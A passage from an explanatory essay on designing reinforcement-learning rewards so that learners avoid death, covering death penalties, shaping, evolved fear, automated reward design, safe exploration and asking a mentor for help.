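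*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling, any added reward not based on a potential can change which policy is best in some environment. Such a reward can still be safe in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that are. For example, the fixed warning of −2 is harmless in the original corridor. A designer who knows the task well can use such a reward, but one who expects the task to change should prefer a potential.

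### Flat penalties for death and injury

The cruder option is to subtract a fixed amount whenever the learner dies. Nothing offsets this penalty, so it can change the optimal policy, which is sometimes the purpose.

In the income version of the corridor, a learner that dies loses only its future income, worth 10 at a gamma of 0.99. With 300 cells, the learner should take the bait. A death penalty of 11 is just enough to make leaving better, but it also applies everywhere else. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 0.5 and kills one traveller in 40. The average loss of income is 0.25, so the shortcut is worth using. The penalty raises the average loss to 0.525, so the learner walks round. This is correct if the designer minds deaths that much. But if the designer added the penalty only to speed up learning, avoiding the shortcut is a mistake that more training won't fix.

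Penalties for losing health give the learner a signal before it dies. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 receives 0.01 for each heart it regains and loses 0.01 for each heart it loses. This is almost potential-based shaping, with a potential of 0.01 per heart. The potential is zero at death, as required, because a dead player has no hearts, but the reward leaves out the discount factor gamma on the next state's potential. Leaving it out is equivalent to adding a bonus of 0.0003 per step at full health, which comes to a discounted total of 0.1 over an endless life. That equals the penalty for losing all ten hearts, so the health term also made survival itself more valuable.

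*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) tested flat penalties in a setting where episodes can end well after the actions that caused them to end. An outside observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, dislikes certain actions and becomes more likely to stop the episode as those actions accumulate. The learner isn't told which actions these are. In one driving game, it can see coins on the road but has to learn from when episodes are stopped that it shouldn't collect them.

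The paper's own method, TermPG, adds no penalty. It trains networks to model each stoppage as the result of summed costs from recent actions, gives the running total to the learner, and discounts future reward more heavily when a stoppage looks likely. The scores below exclude the penalties. The last four tasks are simplified Atari games.

| Task | No penalty | Flat penalty | TermPG |
|---|---|---|---|
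| Driving, coins to avoid | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| Driving, stoppages modelled on people | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| *Space Invaders* | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| *Breakout* | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| *Asterix* | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The flat penalty raised the average score in four tasks and lowered it in two, although with five runs each, several of these differences could be due to chance. TermPG had the highest average in every task but trained 67% slower. The flat penalty probably helped less because it makes the ending worse without helping the learner find what led to it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use only the environment's own reward, since working out the causes helped more than adding to the reward.

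### The Doom player that stopped shooting

Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play Doom, a first-person shooter, from screen pixels. The score is kills minus suicides. They considered this reward too rare and too delayed to learn from, since a kill requires finding an enemy, aiming and waiting for a slow rocket to land.

They therefore added small rewards for picking up items and small penalties for losing health and using ammunition. A separate navigation network received rewards for picking up items and covering distance, and a penalty for walking on lava.

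The finished program outperformed the average human player against the game's built-in opponents, with 5.1 kills for each death compared with 1.5. On maps it hadn't trained on, adding the movement network cut deaths in 15 minutes from 10 to 6. But this measures the effect of a second network with its own rewards. Lample and Chaplot report no run without the shaped rewards, so the results show that a learner can do well with such rewards but not how much they contributed.

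An earlier version of the agent fired constantly, on the chance that an enemy would wander into the line of fire. With a small penalty for using ammunition it kept firing, and with a large one it never fired.

They concluded that the program couldn't reliably detect enemies, in which case no penalty for shooting could have worked. Suppose a kill earns a reward of 1 and a blind shot succeeds 5% of the time. A learner that can't tell screens apart should always fire if the penalty per shot is below 0.05 and never fire if it is higher. A learner that can see enemies, and hits 30% of the time when one is in view, should fire only at those moments for any penalty up to 0.3.

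Lample and Chaplot also trained their network to predict whether an enemy was on the screen. This raised its best ratio of kills to deaths from under 2 to over 4 without changing the reward. Before penalising a dangerous choice, a designer should check that the learner can distinguish it from a safe one.

### Rewards chosen for a limited learner

The reward the designer cares about is the best one to train on if the learner will find the best policy, but most learners won't. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) distinguished the training reward from the designer's objective, which they called *fitness*. They searched for the reward that led a particular learner to the highest fitness over its lifetime. If the search includes the fitness-based reward itself, the best reward found can't do worse than that one on average.

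Their first learner was an ordinary Q-learner in a grid with two boxes of food. It had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped, and each meal added 1 to its fitness. They tried 54,000 reward functions and averaged the results over 200 worlds. The best one rewarded eating, but it also gave more reward for opening a box than for being hungry elsewhere. In one condition, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of the learner's 20,000 steps. A learner with this reward spent that time opening the boxes, so it had already learned to open them when food arrived. It then moved back and forth between the two boxes, while a learner with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one.

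In the second experiment, the learner looked for a worm that moved to another corridor whenever it was eaten. The learner planned with a model built on the false assumption that it could see everything relevant, so it expected to find worms where it had found them before. When it was rewarded only for eating, it got stuck in most worlds and did worse than random movement. The best reward put a large weight on doing things the learner hadn't done recently, and raised fitness by several orders of magnitude.

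A potential-based reward couldn't have achieved this, because the learners needed a permanent influence on their behavior. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of such a reward disappears as the learners learn, and that it preserves a best policy these learners could not reach.

Both experiments support added fear only by analogy, because the learner could not die in either. A closer case is the corridor that allowed only fifty deaths, where a fixed warning of −2 helped.

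### Warnings that evolution supplied

Pain and fear are examples of added rewards that work. An animal can't learn from its own death, but its species can adapt, because animals that feared the right things left more descendants. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as learning at two levels. A slow outer process, such as natural selection, uses outcomes that nobody can fake, like death or bankruptcy, to shape a fast inner process. The inner process learns from more frequent signals that may be misleading.

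The essay's best evidence comes from people who don't feel pain. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks that would warn patients with leprosy or diabetes when they were injuring themselves. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the injury would come later. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous, then switched it back on.

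These patients knew what the warnings meant and were far more capable general learners than any Atari program, but they still chose an immediate benefit over avoiding a delayed harm. A warning seems to work only if it is part of the sum the learner is maximising and the learner can't turn it off, which is the same condition Sutton and Barto place on reward.

Evolution can build in a warning only for what the body can detect. For example, *Reward Function Design* explains that genes can specify a reaction to seeing a spider, but not to having a good reason to believe one is nearby. If the bad feeling came only from seeing the spider, a person could get rid of it by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that a predictor in the brain extends the reaction to suspected spiders and produces a real penalty in both cases. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues works similarly over a fixed number of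 steps.

David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this arrangement in 1991. Their creatures lived in a world with food and predators but no hand-written reward. Each creature inherited one network that evaluated its situation and another that chose its actions. The evaluation network stayed fixed during the creature's life, and the creature used its output to train the action network. Creatures that inherited a poor evaluation network tended to die before reproducing. Populations with both evolution and learning tended to last longer than those with only one.

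Someone who wants the agent to learn from the environment's reward alone can reasonably reply that adding a warning signal only moves the search for a reward to an outer loop. Fear evolved through selection on survival and reproduction alone, over a vast number of deaths. On this view, pain is part of a solution that evolution reached by pure trial and error, and a designer who copies it skips the learning that produced it.

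That seems right about where warnings come from, but it doesn't help someone with one robot, who can't run the outer loop. The 2010 experiments needed roughly 100 billion simulated steps to choose a reward for a learner that ran for only 10,000 steps.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that an agent that fully understood cause and effect in its world would do best by valuing only descendants. Without that understanding, it does better if it also values things like eating. So the better a learner understands its world, the less an added warning can help it and the more a wrong one can harm it.

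### Programs that design rewards

Designers can now automate the writing and revising of reward functions. Eureka, released in 2023 by researchers at NVIDIA and several universities, has a language model write reward functions as code. It trains a learner on each one, then asks the model to improve them based on the results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Auto MC-Reward, a 2024 system for Minecraft, uses a language model both to write rewards and to study failed attempts. The resulting rewards taught the player to avoid lava while looking for diamonds.

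REvolve (2025) evolves reward functions over several generations. People watch videos of the resulting behaviour and say which they prefer, and their preferences determine which reward functions are kept. This suits tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to specify.

Work from 2026 on language-model agents automates only the reward for each turn of a long task. *From Outcomes to Steps*, for instance, credits actions according to changes in the predicted chance of success. These changes have the form of a potential-based reward, with the prediction as the potential, so the method is close to shaping with a potential learned from the agent's own experience.

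Automatic design inherits any flaw in the outer score. If the search scores learners on episodes too short for the penalty to arrive, a reward that encourages "take" will score well. The search also adds deaths. If it trains 80 learners and each dies 100 times, there are 8,000 deaths before the chosen learner begins its work, which is acceptable in a simulator but out of the question with real robots.

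### Making the world easier first

A designer can arrange the early environment so that the plain reward is enough, instead of adding to the reward. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) calls this environment shaping. Its learners lived one long life without resets and received a reward only for completing a task, such as picking up an axe and catching a deer. In the easier version, some deer walked towards the learner. Once it had eaten those, only the deer that ran away were left.

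All tests took place in the unmodified worlds. Learners trained in the easier worlds did better there than learners given extra rewards for approaching or picking up the next object. The extra rewards had biased some learners towards the wrong behaviour.

Randomness also helped. In a salad-making task, learners without resets solved none of the tests because they got stuck in corners and in places without food. When the world changed more often on its own, their success rate rose to 70%, but too much change made it harder to learn long plans. None of the worlds in the study contained permanent death, so it shows how to help learners that get stuck but didn't test how to help them avoid death.

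In the corridor example, the easier world is a shorter corridor. With five cells, one-step Q-learning needs 20 deaths instead of 835 to learn to prefer leaving. But if the designer switches straight to 100 unfamiliar cells, the learner loses that preference after about 44 exploratory trips, long before the new penalty arrives. The designer has to lengthen the corridor gradually or make the learner treat long and short corridors as alike.

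Simulators and recordings also leave the reward alone and spare the learner real deaths, but they can't teach a hazard that they leave out.

### Exploring only where the learner can get back

When death is permanent, one option is to forbid exploration that the learner might not return from. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed such a method in 2012. The learner keeps a belief about what its actions do and explores as much as it can, using only plans that leave it able to return with at least a chosen probability. Finding the best such plan is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm searches a smaller set of plans that are provably safe. They tested it on simulated exploration of Martian terrain, where a rover that slides into a crater may never get out.

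The learner in our corridor would not enter if it were given the information that the cells have no way back, even without any information about the death. This is therefore one of the few kinds of help that work against a danger nobody has foreseen, but it would also keep the learner out of a one-way corridor with a prize at the end.

The learner still needs a reasonable belief about the world before it starts, such as how steep a slope a rover can climb. Risk also accumulates over a lifetime, even if each trip meets a safety threshold. A learner with a 99% chance of returning from each trip has only a 37% chance of returning from all 100 trips.

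### Asking someone who knows

Another option is to let the learner ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first released in 2024 by Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, gives a guarantee for a learner that meets a series of situations and in each either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of those chances because it must avoid catastrophe in every round.

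They first prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The good news needs more assumptions:

- The mentor is available and behaves safely. The guarantee compares the learner with the mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor is reckless.
- What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.
- The mentor's behaviour is simple enough for an ordinary learner to pick up from examples if mistakes were harmless.

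Under these assumptions, the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor for help and its overall disadvantage compared with the mentor both fall towards zero as the learner's life gets longer. A 2025 follow-up by Plaut, Russell and colleagues extends the approach to environments where actions have lasting and irreversible effects.

A cruder rule shows why simplicity is needed. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and the learner asks for help whenever a new situation is more than 0.01 away from every situation it has already asked about. It will ask at most about 100 questions in total. If ten such numbers describe each situation, the same rule may need 10²⁰ questions.

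A mentor has an advantage over any reward when penalties are delayed, because someone else has already worked out the cause of death. The learner copies "leave" without ever walking the corridor, so it doesn't have to link the death to an earlier choice, however long the delay. The environment's reward stays unchanged, but the learner no longer discovers danger for itself, which a purist would want it to do, and copying doesn't protect it from hazards the mentor doesn't know about.

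### Matching the help to the problem

The right help depends on which condition failed. A shaping potential won't help if dying is optimal, nor will a bigger penalty if the learner can't see the danger. Several rows of the table can apply at once. In a corridor of 1,000 cells without a reset, the learner still dies unless the designer both corrects the discounting and supplies a mentor or some other prior knowledge.

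| What the checks found | Help to try first | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dying is optimal at the chosen gamma | Raise gamma, or add a death penalty if the designer really does mind deaths | Learning becomes unstable, or the learner refuses worthwhile risks |
| The learner can't tell the fatal choice from a safe one | Better observations, or extra training in recognising the danger | The designer doesn't know which features matter |
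| The penalty doesn't reach the choice | Longer returns or replay, then a potential | A wrong potential delays learning |
| Learning takes too many deaths | A simulator, recordings or an easier starting world | The practice world lacks the real hazard |
| Death is permanent | A mentor, or exploration limited to recoverable states | The mentor is wrong, or the learner avoids useful one-way choices |
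| The learner relapses | Freeze it, or keep old deaths and the steps before them in memory, then consider intrinsic fear | A frozen learner can't adapt, and a fearful one may become timid |
| Nobody knows about the hazard | Exploration limited to recoverable states | The learner's belief about what is recoverable is wrong |
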